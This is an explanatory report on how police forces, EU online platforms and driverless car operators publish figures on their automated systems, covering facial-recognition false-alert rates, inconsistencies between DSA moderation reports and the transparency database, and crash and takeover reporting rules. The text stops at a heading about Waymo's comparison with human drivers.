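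The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) has a row for each deployment. On March 18, for example, officers spent five and a quarter hours on the High Road in Wood Green, in north London. The cameras scanned an estimated 31,360 faces, and the watchlist had 17,338 entries. Of the 22 alerts, officers confirmed 19 as correct and two as false, and the Met counted the remaining one as true but unconfirmed. Ten alerts ended in an arrest, one in some other outcome and 11 in no action.

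From January through August 2026, the table lists 240 deployments, about 4.0 million faces, 2,372 alerts and 1,230 arrests. A few rows contain mistakes. For example, the Met recorded three alerts and three arrests at King's Cross on May 16, but put no alerts in the true or false column. These mistakes are too rare to change the totals much, and readers can find them only because the Met publishes each row.

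Outsiders have used the rows to check what the Met says about its methods. Garbett counted deployments by borough and found 75 in Westminster since 2020, 55 in Croydon and one in Barnet. The Met has said that it tailors each watchlist to the deployment's purpose and place, but Garbett suspects that it keeps adding names to a standard list. The 2026 table supports this suspicion because it shows lists of almost the same size, which would be very unlikely if each were tailored separately. On January 6 the Met used a list of 16,843 in Ilford and one of 16,834 in Harrow, on the other side of London. Two days later the lists for Harlesden and Hammersmith had 16,846 and 16,844.

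Other forces publish similar data. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has nearly the same columns as the Met's but omits the threshold, which the Met set at 0.64 for every deployment listed in 2026. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether one force has fewer false alerts than the other because its system is better or because its threshold is stricter.

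### Two false-alert rates

The Met reports a false alert rate of 0.006% in Wood Green, which is the two false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. Those two were 9% of the 22 alerts.

The same choice of denominator affects the annual figures. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a press release on the force's report for September 2024 to September 2025, calls the false alert rate "exceptionally low", at 0.0003% of more than three million faces. There were ten false alerts. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives the total number of alerts as 2,077. As a share of alerts, the false alert rate is 0.48%, or one in 208, more than 1,400 times the Met's figure.

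Both rates are correct. The rate per face measures how likely the system is to wrongly flag a passerby who is not on the watchlist. When an officer receives an alert, the chance that it is wrong is given by the share of alerts, so that is the rate that matters in judging whether an alert is a good enough reason to stop someone.

The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, ran a trial of facial recognition at London stations. By June 2026 they had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). False alerts were therefore 100% of alerts but less than 0.001% of faces scanned.

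| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Met, January to August 2026 | About 4.0 million | 2,372 | 13 | 0.0003% | 0.55% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The railway trial did as well as the Met on false matches per face scanned. By September its rate had improved, because it had scanned more than 500,000 faces and still had only one false match. But *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial had cost £320,000 and had led directly to no arrests.

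The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, uses the more flattering rate in its guidance. It suggests that false alerts should usually be at most 0.1% of the people who pass the cameras. Even if all 2,077 of the Met's alerts had been wrong, the rate would have been 0.07%, which is within that limit.

Publishing the false share of alerts as well would do the Met little harm. SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition* calculates from the deployment records that this share fell from 87.5% in 2020, when the Met deployed the system only three times, to 0.56% in 2025. The 2026 figure depends somewhat on 37 alerts that the Met counts as true but unconfirmed. If all of them were mistakes, about 2% of that year's alerts would be false.

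The number of faces scanned is an estimate, and it can include the same person more than once. The Met says it immediately deletes the biometric data of passers-by who are not wanted, so it cannot tell whether it has scanned one of them before. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, therefore probably overstated the number of individuals when it objected that the Met had scanned over three million people in a year. But someone who often passes the cameras runs a small risk of a false alert each time.

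### Wanted people the cameras missed

If the system fails to recognize someone on the watchlist, it produces no alert, so the miss does not appear in the Met's public table. The College of Policing asks forces to record a "true recognition rate", the share of watchlisted people passing the cameras whom the system recognizes, and to report it to the senior officer responsible. The Met's table does not include this rate. A force cannot calculate it from deployments alone, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past. It can estimate the rate by adding volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and having the volunteers walk past the cameras.

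The missing rate could greatly change how one judges the system. The Met had about 2,360 alerts in the first eight months of 2026 that it did not classify as false. If the system recognized nine in ten of the watchlisted people who passed, it missed about 260, but if it recognized seven in ten, it missed about 1,000. The false alert rate could be the same in both cases. A force can lower its false alert rate by raising the threshold, but the system then misses more of the people the force is looking for, so it is hard to interpret either rate without the other.

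The Met got roughly one true alert for every 1,700 faces. At that rate, the British Transport Police's railway trial, which scanned 330,000 faces, would have produced nearly 200 true alerts, but it produced none. The force may have used a much shorter watchlist, few wanted people may have passed the cameras, or the system may have failed to recognize them. A force deciding whether to continue such a trial would need to know which of these explains the result.

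### What happened after an alert

Just over half of the Met's alerts in 2026 ended in an arrest, and 861 of them, or 36%, ended in no action. Garbett reports that in 2025 the cameras led to 1,130 arrests, while 925 people were stopped without further action. If the 925 figure comes from the "no action" column, it probably overstates the number of people stopped somewhat. That column includes false alerts, and the Met says officers did not stop four of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in the force's reporting year.

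Many of the alerts that don't lead to an arrest are correct, because the watchlist also includes people the police are not seeking to arrest, including some registered sex offenders who must obey court orders. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The Met considers such checks part of the benefit. It cites a man flagged by the cameras in Lewisham who turned out to be using a private browser that a court had forbidden, and who is serving 20 months for the breach. Big Brother Watch objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Readers who see only "no action" cannot distinguish a short check on a sex offender from the mistaken questioning of a stranger.

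The table also omits how long officers held people. In February 2024 the system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson. Officers held him for 30 minutes outside London Bridge station and, according to SE Londoner, demanded fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. A table like the Met's would list this as one false alert and no arrest. The Met says that in its 2024–25 reporting year officers stopped six wrongly flagged people and spoke to each for less than five minutes, so it can find out how long a stop lasted, at least after a false alert. But when Garbett asked whether people could have proof of the delay to show their employers, the mayor said that police need not make a record when they stop and speak to someone.

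Thompson took the Metropolitan Police to the High Court. The force announced in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the court had found its policy compatible with human rights law. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, stressed that only 12 false alerts occurred in 2025 and that none led to an arrest. That is a strong point in the Met's favor, but Thompson's complaint was about a stop, not an arrest.

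The Met reports what followed the arrests only in its press releases. They list more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 and more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned, or about two-thirds. The force emphasizes that over a quarter of the arrests in its 2024–25 report involved violence against women and girls. Garbett points out that the most common offenses in the same report were theft and related crimes. Both statements can be true, but they support different views of whether the technology is worth its intrusion. A breakdown by offense in the deployment table would let readers judge each year for themselves.

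Readers also cannot work out from the table how much officer time each arrest took, because it gives the length of each deployment but not the number of officers. The Met has declined to give Garbett that number, even as an average. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests in six months with fixed cameras in Croydon. Without knowing how many officers were present, readers cannot tell whether those officers would have made more arrests doing other work. The release also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from other causes.

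### False alerts and ethnicity

Eight of the ten people listed as falsely flagged in the Met's 2024–25 report were Black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the force's reply that the sample is very small and the imbalance "not statistically significant". The force also cites National Physical Laboratory tests that found the system balanced for ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the Met uses. Garbett answers that the burden of proving one's identity still falls unevenly on Londoners.

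Ten cases are too few to show whether the software is biased. Whether eight is surprisingly many depends on what share of the scanned faces belonged to Black people, which the deployment table doesn't give. Laboratory tests can help show whether the software treats similar photographs alike. They cannot show who is affected by its mistakes on the street, because that also depends on where the police put the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist.

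The choice of places is easier to study, because the table gives the location of every deployment. Garbett found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 took place in wards where the White share of the population is below the London average. According to SE Londoner, the Met attributes the demographic pattern of its alerts to its focus on crime hotspots. SE Londoner counters that arrests from facial recognition don't follow the distribution of offenses across London. People in the chosen areas pass the cameras more often, so they would get more of the false alerts even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. The table has no column for ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the 13 false alerts of 2026 followed the same ethnic pattern as the earlier ten.

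## Online platforms' reports on automated moderation in the EU

Online platforms in the European Union must file a public record every time they restrict a user's post, product listing or account, whereas the Metropolitan Police publish a row of figures for each deployment of their cameras. Platforms that use software to delete posts are deployers too. Many of the largest also build that software, so they can't claim that only a vendor has the information.

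The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* describes more automated decisions in detail than any other reporting system, with about 3.8 billion records in 180 days. Much of that total has little to do with speech. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a private tally of the same data, shows that a few marketplaces dominate it and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

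### One record per decision, and a report every six months

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that restricts content must send the user a "statement of reasons" and file a copy in the Commission's public database "without undue delay". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) describes a form with 35 fields, including one that assigns the decision to one of 17 categories, such as scams or the protection of minors. Other fields record whether the platform relied on the law or its own terms, whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated. The record omits the content for privacy reasons, so a reader can count the posts a platform removed as hate speech but can't check whether any of them was hateful.

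The DSA also requires periodic reports with totals. Most platforms publish one a year, but "very large" ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, publish two. These larger platforms report how many restrictions they imposed, how many of those were automated, how accurate the automated systems are in each official EU language, and how many users complained and with what result. They also report how many moderators they have for each language and how many users they have in each country.

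The reports and the database should describe the same decisions, so outsiders can check one against the other. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared the two for Instagram. One Instagram report listed nearly 18 million account terminations, while the database had 12.6 million for the same period. The next report listed fewer than the database, 18.5 million compared with 23.7 million.

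### What the common template changed

Such checks took a lot of work because each company designed its own report. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposed automating them, but the plan had to include software to read numbers from charts and PDF tables.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these formats with a single set of spreadsheets, which platforms had to use for data from July 1, 2025. It set the reporting periods, required companies to publish each report within two months of the period's end, and required them to keep every version online for at least five years. A company may correct a report if it clearly marks the new version. Snap published its report for Snapchat on February 27, 2026 and a corrected version on April 1, according to its *European Union DSA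 Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026).

The Commission also aligned the categories in the database with those in the spreadsheets. After the first round of reports, it announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) that people could now easily compare platforms and check the database and spreadsheets against each other at scale. Researchers tried to do this within months.

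### Eight platforms and 630 million records

For *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first harmonized reports of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube, which cover the second half of 2025. They also downloaded all 630.27 million database records that the eight platforms filed for those months. They compared user numbers, filing delays, automation, actions the platforms took on their own initiative, and actions that followed an outside notice. They graded each platform on timeliness, consistency, completeness and formatting, and found none adequate on all four.

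Platforms' records vary widely in how much automation they show. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while X marked almost none. X's figure is hard to believe because its records also show that it acted on nearly all the content on the day a user posted it. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but did not mark a single database record as fully automated. Pinterest almost always recorded that a person detected the content and that the decision was partly automated, but in its report it claimed very high levels of full automation.

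Some of this confusion probably comes from the forms. The database offers three answers about the decision, but the template has rows only for measures taken "solely" by automated means and measures taken without them. It has no row for removals that software proposes and a person approves, so readers must work out that number by subtraction. The template is also ambiguous about what "solely" applies to. One column's title refers to measures taken after detection by solely automated means, which could include a post that software found and a moderator then removed. The column's instructions refer instead to measures taken solely by automated means, which would exclude that post. Neither the database nor the template records how often moderators reject what the software proposes.

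The database and a platform's report can agree closely on the number of decisions but differ on the share that was automated. For YouTube's advertisements, the database has 48.98 million own-initiative actions and the report has 48.25 million, a difference of less than 2%. But the automated share is far higher in the report.

The platforms also differed in how quickly they filed. LinkedIn and Snapchat filed every day with almost no delay, and YouTube usually filed a day late. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days of the half-year and had a median delay of 17.6 days. X filed nothing on 52 days and had a median delay of 30.9 days. A regulator watching the database during an election could have followed LinkedIn's decisions as they happened but would have seen many of X's only after the vote.

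### Two counts of the same decisions

The two channels differ greatly for some platforms. The table gives Trujillo and colleagues' counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, and of actions that followed a notice of illegal content from an ordinary user or organization.

| Platform | Own initiative, database | Own initiative, report | After notices, database | After notices, report |
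|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | None | 388,095 |

X has sent the database only decisions about illegal content since the database opened, so the 20.87 million actions it took under its own terms are missing. Its periodic report is much better, which suggests to the researchers that separate teams prepare the report and the database submissions.

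Snapchat's mismatch may come from mislabeling. If Snapchat files ordinary user complaints in the database as legal notices, the database would show far too many notices and too few actions taken on the company's own initiative. Snapchat has mixed up such terms before. Tessa and colleagues note that it recorded notices from "trusted flaggers", an official status under the DSA, before the EU had given that status to anyone, apparently because it had an internal program of the same name.

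Gaps like these may also come from how a company produces its records. Sekwenz and colleagues report that Instagram acknowledges, in its own risk assessment, that some database records are generated afterwards from system logs instead of taken directly from the moderation process. Extracts made from different logs at different times can easily disagree, even if nobody intends to mislead.

The comparison cannot show which channel is right. Matching counts also do not prove completeness, because a platform could leave the same decisions out of both channels.

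### YouTube's 47 million Dutch users

Platforms must report their average monthly users in each EU country. Regulators use the numbers to decide which companies count as very large, and dividing moderation actions by users is the natural way to compare how heavily platforms moderate. YouTube reported 47 million users for the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, so its figure cannot be a count of individual residents.

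The legal definition of a user includes companies and visitors, so Trujillo and colleagues generously added 8.5 million enterprises and 2 million monthly tourists to the population, which gave 28.5 million possible users. YouTube's figure is 1.65 times that. Google, which owns YouTube, says in its report that as a rule of thumb, users should generally not outnumber residents and active enterprises combined, and YouTube's figure breaks that rule too. Google complains that the Commission gives no precise method, and adds that privacy protections limit its ability to recognize one person on several devices. That would explain some double counting, but the figures are for signed-in users, whom Google should find easier to recognize.

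Overstating the number of users makes every per-user rate look smaller. If all 18 million Dutch residents used YouTube and nobody else did, the true number of removals per user would be 2.6 times the figure calculated from the report. The researchers almost missed the chance to check because YouTube left the user numbers out of its machine-readable file and linked to a PDF instead.

### Three measures of accuracy

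The template includes three measures of automated moderation. *Accuracy* is the share of tested items that the system classified correctly. *Precision* is the share of its removals that were correct. *Recall*, which medical studies call sensitivity, is the share of rule-breaking items that it caught.

Accuracy is the least informative of the three when violations are rare. If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, a filter with 52% recall and 96% precision removes 520 of them, misses 480 and wrongly removes about 22 posts that break no rules. Those 502 errors in a million posts give it an accuracy of 99.95%, although it missed nearly half the violations. A filter that removed nothing would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

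Those are the precision and recall that Facebook reported, together with an accuracy of 100%. TikTok reported an accuracy of only 91.8%, but better precision and much better recall. It scores worse on accuracy mainly because it seems to have tested a very different mix of content. If a platform's three figures come from one sample, they determine what share of that sample broke the rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

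For TikTok, this is 0.082 ÷ 0.085, or about 96%. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of sample breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
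| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

Facebook's sample seems to resemble what people post, while TikTok's consists almost entirely of violations, so accuracy on one cannot be inferred from accuracy on the other. Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall figures cannot all come from one sample, because a system with that precision and recall would be at least 89% accurate on any mix of content. Snapchat may have combined results from several systems or countries in different ways. If other platforms did the same, the shares in the last column are only rough guides.

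Taken at face value, YouTube's recall for ordinary videos and comments means that its software catches about one violation in 670. That is hard to reconcile with the 30 million own-initiative actions in the same report, so YouTube probably measured recall against something unusual. Its recall for advertisements is nearly perfect.

The European Commission is partly to blame, because its instructions list the three measures without giving formulas or explaining how to draw a sample. The Commission also asks for recall "for automatically removed content", which makes no sense taken literally, because recall depends on the violations a system missed, and those are not among the posts it removed. Platforms must explain their choice of indicators in a text field, which helps readers who take the time to read it but does not make the numbers comparable.

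The breakdown by language is also incomplete, which matters because a system trained mostly on English may do badly in Maltese, and an overall figure would not show that. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content. That is a fair reason, but figures for a multilingual country such as Belgium don't show how well the software works in Dutch.

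Even so, the template was an improvement. With the earlier reports, Sekwenz and colleagues had to compare an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4% for Instagram with an accuracy of 98.6% and an error rate of 1.4% for TikTok. An overturn rate includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and corrected, so Instagram's software could have been better or worse than TikTok's.

All these measures take the platform's rules as the standard. A system that faithfully enforces a foolish rule scores 100%.

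### Why 30% is not the error rate

The DSA reports count a decision as reversed when the platform undoes it after a user complains. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%) of them.

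A 30% reversal rate on appeal does not mean that platforms get 30% of all their decisions wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 10,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 3,000. The reversals are 30% of the appealed removals but only 0.3% of all removals. If they corrected the only mistakes, the error rate is 0.3%. If the unappealed removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it could be 30%. The appeals alone cannot show where the true rate lies between these figures, or whether it is higher.

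The lower end seems more likely, because people have more reason to appeal when they have done nothing wrong. But Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that many innocent users never appeal, and that some groups appeal much more readily than others. Someone who loses a shop's account, for example, is more likely to appeal than someone whose joke is removed.

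Users appeal a small share of decisions. At the recent pace of 3.8 billion records in 180 days, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years, and the 165 million that users appealed are about 1% of that. This estimate is very rough because the pace has varied and the total includes many delistings by marketplaces. The share could be much higher on social media alone.

The number of reversals a platform reports also depends on how easy it is for users to complain. A platform that hides its appeal button will have fewer reversals to report even if it makes just as many mistakes. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram do not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

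The 30% is also hard to use as a measure of AI's mistakes, because the template does not separate complaints about automated decisions from complaints about decisions by people. The figure may reflect careless moderators as much as poor software. The template's total also counts complaints that a platform removed too much together with complaints that it refused to remove something.

Reversals are better for detecting a change. Davy examined a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's removals and other actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This is good evidence that at least some of the additional removals were wrong, though it does not show how many. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook sensibly advised publishing the reversal rate, but never as the only measure of accuracy.

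### When outsiders decide

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That is higher than the platforms' own rate of 30%, but the two rates come from different sets of cases. Very few users find an outside body and fill in its forms, and those who do are unusually determined, so 52% is an even worse estimate of the general error rate than 30%.

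These rates can also include decisions in which nobody looked at the post. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger bodies, made about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. In 7,378 of them, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of the 2,907 in which the centre could see the content. Readers need to know whether an "overturn rate" includes defaults, and the Commission does not say whether its 52% does.

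The 59% also combines two kinds of error. The centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave reported content up. For suspended accounts, the most common type of dispute, it received the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases and overturned 35%.

Another body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues present this in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* as a reason for platforms to value outside review. Two of them work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system. But they acknowledge that in cases about restricted content where User Rights expected to receive that content, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user.

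A ruling does not bind the platform. According to User Rights, TikTok handled the content as the body recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Publishing this figure is useful because winning a dispute does little for users if the platform does not act on the ruling.

### Costs, and what the template did not fix

The data have let outsiders discover things that no platform announced, for example that X leaves most of its decisions out of the database. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof et al., 2024) estimated that over 99.8% of the records cite the platform's own terms rather than the law, which means that private rules govern nearly all the moderation the EU is trying to oversee. The Commission later put the share at 99% for the first half of 2025.

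There is less evidence that regulators have acted on the data. Trujillo and colleagues mention several formal proceedings over alleged transparency failures, but Sekwenz and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Commission's investigations had not yet disclosed any specific breach of the articles on reports and statements of reasons. If contradictions as large as Snapchat's or X's have no consequences, platforms have little reason to spend money resolving them.

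Some of the burden falls on readers. The daily files already took up about a terabyte in early 2025, according to slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source programmers. The European Commission offers a dashboard for people who cannot handle that much data, but the Commission's *Explore Data Overview* rates the technical skill needed for its more powerful tools as high.

Some of the remaining faults would be easy to fix. Several platforms used the wrong code for Greece, TikTok entered country codes for some languages, and X listed more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. A program could reject files with such errors before publication, as Trujillo and colleagues recommend. They also want the Commission to define full and partial automation precisely, and to set conditions under which platforms may add data that do not fit the template, such as YouTube's separate figures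 for ads.

The categories also need revision. One of the 17, which Snapchat chose for 93% of its records, is a catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms. Ranucci and colleagues point out that its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories. Since every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, a platform can choose the catch-all over a more specific category without being wrong.

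Even with better forms, the platforms would still supply every figure themselves. Tessa and colleagues propose that regulators and approved researchers obtain the moderated posts, which the DSA allows, and compare them with the database. That would show whether the records are complete, and reviewers could also judge a sample of the decisions. It would cost far more than checking spreadsheets, and it depends on the platforms' cooperation. In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found both TikTok and Meta in breach of their duty to give researchers adequate access even to public data, according to EU Reporter.

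## Driverless car operators' reports of miles, crashes and human takeovers

Driverless cars are the one use of AI for which companies have reported volume, overrides and incidents. Volume is miles driven, an incident is a crash, and the nearest thing to an override is a test driver taking over from the car. No single reporting system collects all three. US federal regulators collect crash reports, California has collected test miles and takeovers, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, publishes the miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

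Waymo is both developer and deployer because it builds the driving software and runs the taxi service. It has sensor records of its cars' crashes and can change the software across its fleet without waiting for a customer to complain. But it also has no customer that runs the software and can check its claims, as the Dublin hospital could by comparing Aidoc's alerts with its own radiologists' reports. A taxi passenger sees only one trip, and the police reports available to outsiders cover only some crashes.

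### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, has required companies with automated vehicles to report crashes. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. They apply only to manufacturers and operators that the agency names, and it named 106 as of May 2026. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road.

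A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This window allows for the time it takes to hand control back to a person. It also means a company must still report a crash if the system switched itself off just before impact. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was.

| Deadline | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
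| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or a towed vehicle | The same, except towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

The duty to report a crash begins when a company receives notice of it from any source, even an unverified allegation. Companies that report late or untruthfully risk penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. A duty that depends on notice works better for taxi fleets than for privately owned cars. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one crash from social media two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when investigators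 called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that program to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to look for crashes.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies may ask it to withhold the system's version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. The narrative is the greatest loss, because it is often the only explanation of what happened. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, examined the reports through 2024. Nearly all the narratives contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some of them entirely.

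In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting crashes that killed someone or sent someone to the hospital from one day to five. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives two good reasons for the change. NHTSA staff often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contacted the agency directly about noteworthy crashes anyway. NHTSA also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash, and it no longer requires reports of many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi.

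Another 2025 change, which lets companies skip the monthly statement when they have no crashes to report, is harder to defend. The lack of a report can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them. The higher threshold also makes trends misleading, since anyone who compares the number of reports before and after June 2025 could mistake the rule change for safer driving.

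When NHTSA asked for comments in 2026, people proposed that the order also require mileage, near misses and independent verification. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May 26 notice, rejected all three. The agency considers the order an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will reopen these questions.

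The agency objects to collecting more mainly because of the burden on companies. It estimates that about 110 companies spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, at a labor cost of some $2.4 million. The objection has some force against requiring reports of every near miss but little against requiring mileage, because a company that runs a fleet of taxis surely knows how far they drove.

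### Why disengagement rates could not be compared

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing and for deploying automated cars. Companies that tested there had to report their miles and *disengagements*, times when the driver or the system ended automated driving because the technology had failed or safety required a person to take over. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* reports more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025.

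Anyone could use both numbers to calculate a takeover rate for each company, but ranking companies by that rate could mislead. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles. The first tests in a crowded downtown, tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and reports all 200 takeovers, or two per thousand miles. The second tests on wide suburban streets, where its drivers take over 100 times. It replays each case in simulation, decides that the car would have coped in 90 of them, and reports only the other ten, or 0.1 per thousand miles. The second company's reported rate is 20 times lower. A factor of ten comes from the way it counts takeovers. The remaining factor of two could come from easier streets, bolder drivers or better software, and readers can't tell which from the reports.

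Ranking companies by their takeover rates also gives them bad incentives. A company can improve its rate by testing on easy roads, even though it would learn more on hard ones. It can also encourage its drivers to wait a little longer before they intervene, which is dangerous because a late takeover can kill somebody, whereas an unnecessary one does almost no harm. The rate is more useful inside the company, where engineers can study each takeover and nobody gains by hiding one. Hospitals that count how often doctors overrule an AI tool have a similar problem, since the count depends on the doctors' habits as well as on the tool.

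California also did not require disengagement reports for cars operating under deployment permits, where the public had most reason to want them. A car without a driver has a driver takeover rate of zero however badly it drives, because nobody is there to take the wheel. A Waymo car in a confusing situation can still request information from a remote worker. The closest equivalent of an override rate would be how often the cars make these requests and how often the answer changes what they do, but Waymo's downloadable safety data cover only miles and crashes.

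The DMV proposed to replace disengagement reports with other measures, including the notices that police issue when a driverless car breaks traffic law. It adopted new rules on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, companies must now report system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking, among other things. The law blog Inside Global Tech notes that robotaxi companies must still meet the separate requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission.

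These measures are an improvement because a car can log them without anyone judging whether a takeover was necessary. But they will still need careful interpretation, because braking hard is sometimes the right response, such as when a child runs into the road. A company whose cars brake hard more often per mile may just be driving on busier streets.

### From crash counts to crash rates

Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes in 2023 that Teoh and colleagues thought a person might have reported to the police, and 47 in 2024. The number nearly tripled, but the cars drove more than four times as far, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

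Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 38 such crashes in 2023. It stopped driverless operations that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise's total was more than twice Waymo's 16, but readers cannot tell from the reports whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous per mile. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage.

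Even when a robotaxi company reports its mileage, its crash rate can be compared with the wrong human rate. The company counts its own cars that crash and its own miles, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile, not the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022, when police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower rate would make it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

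### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

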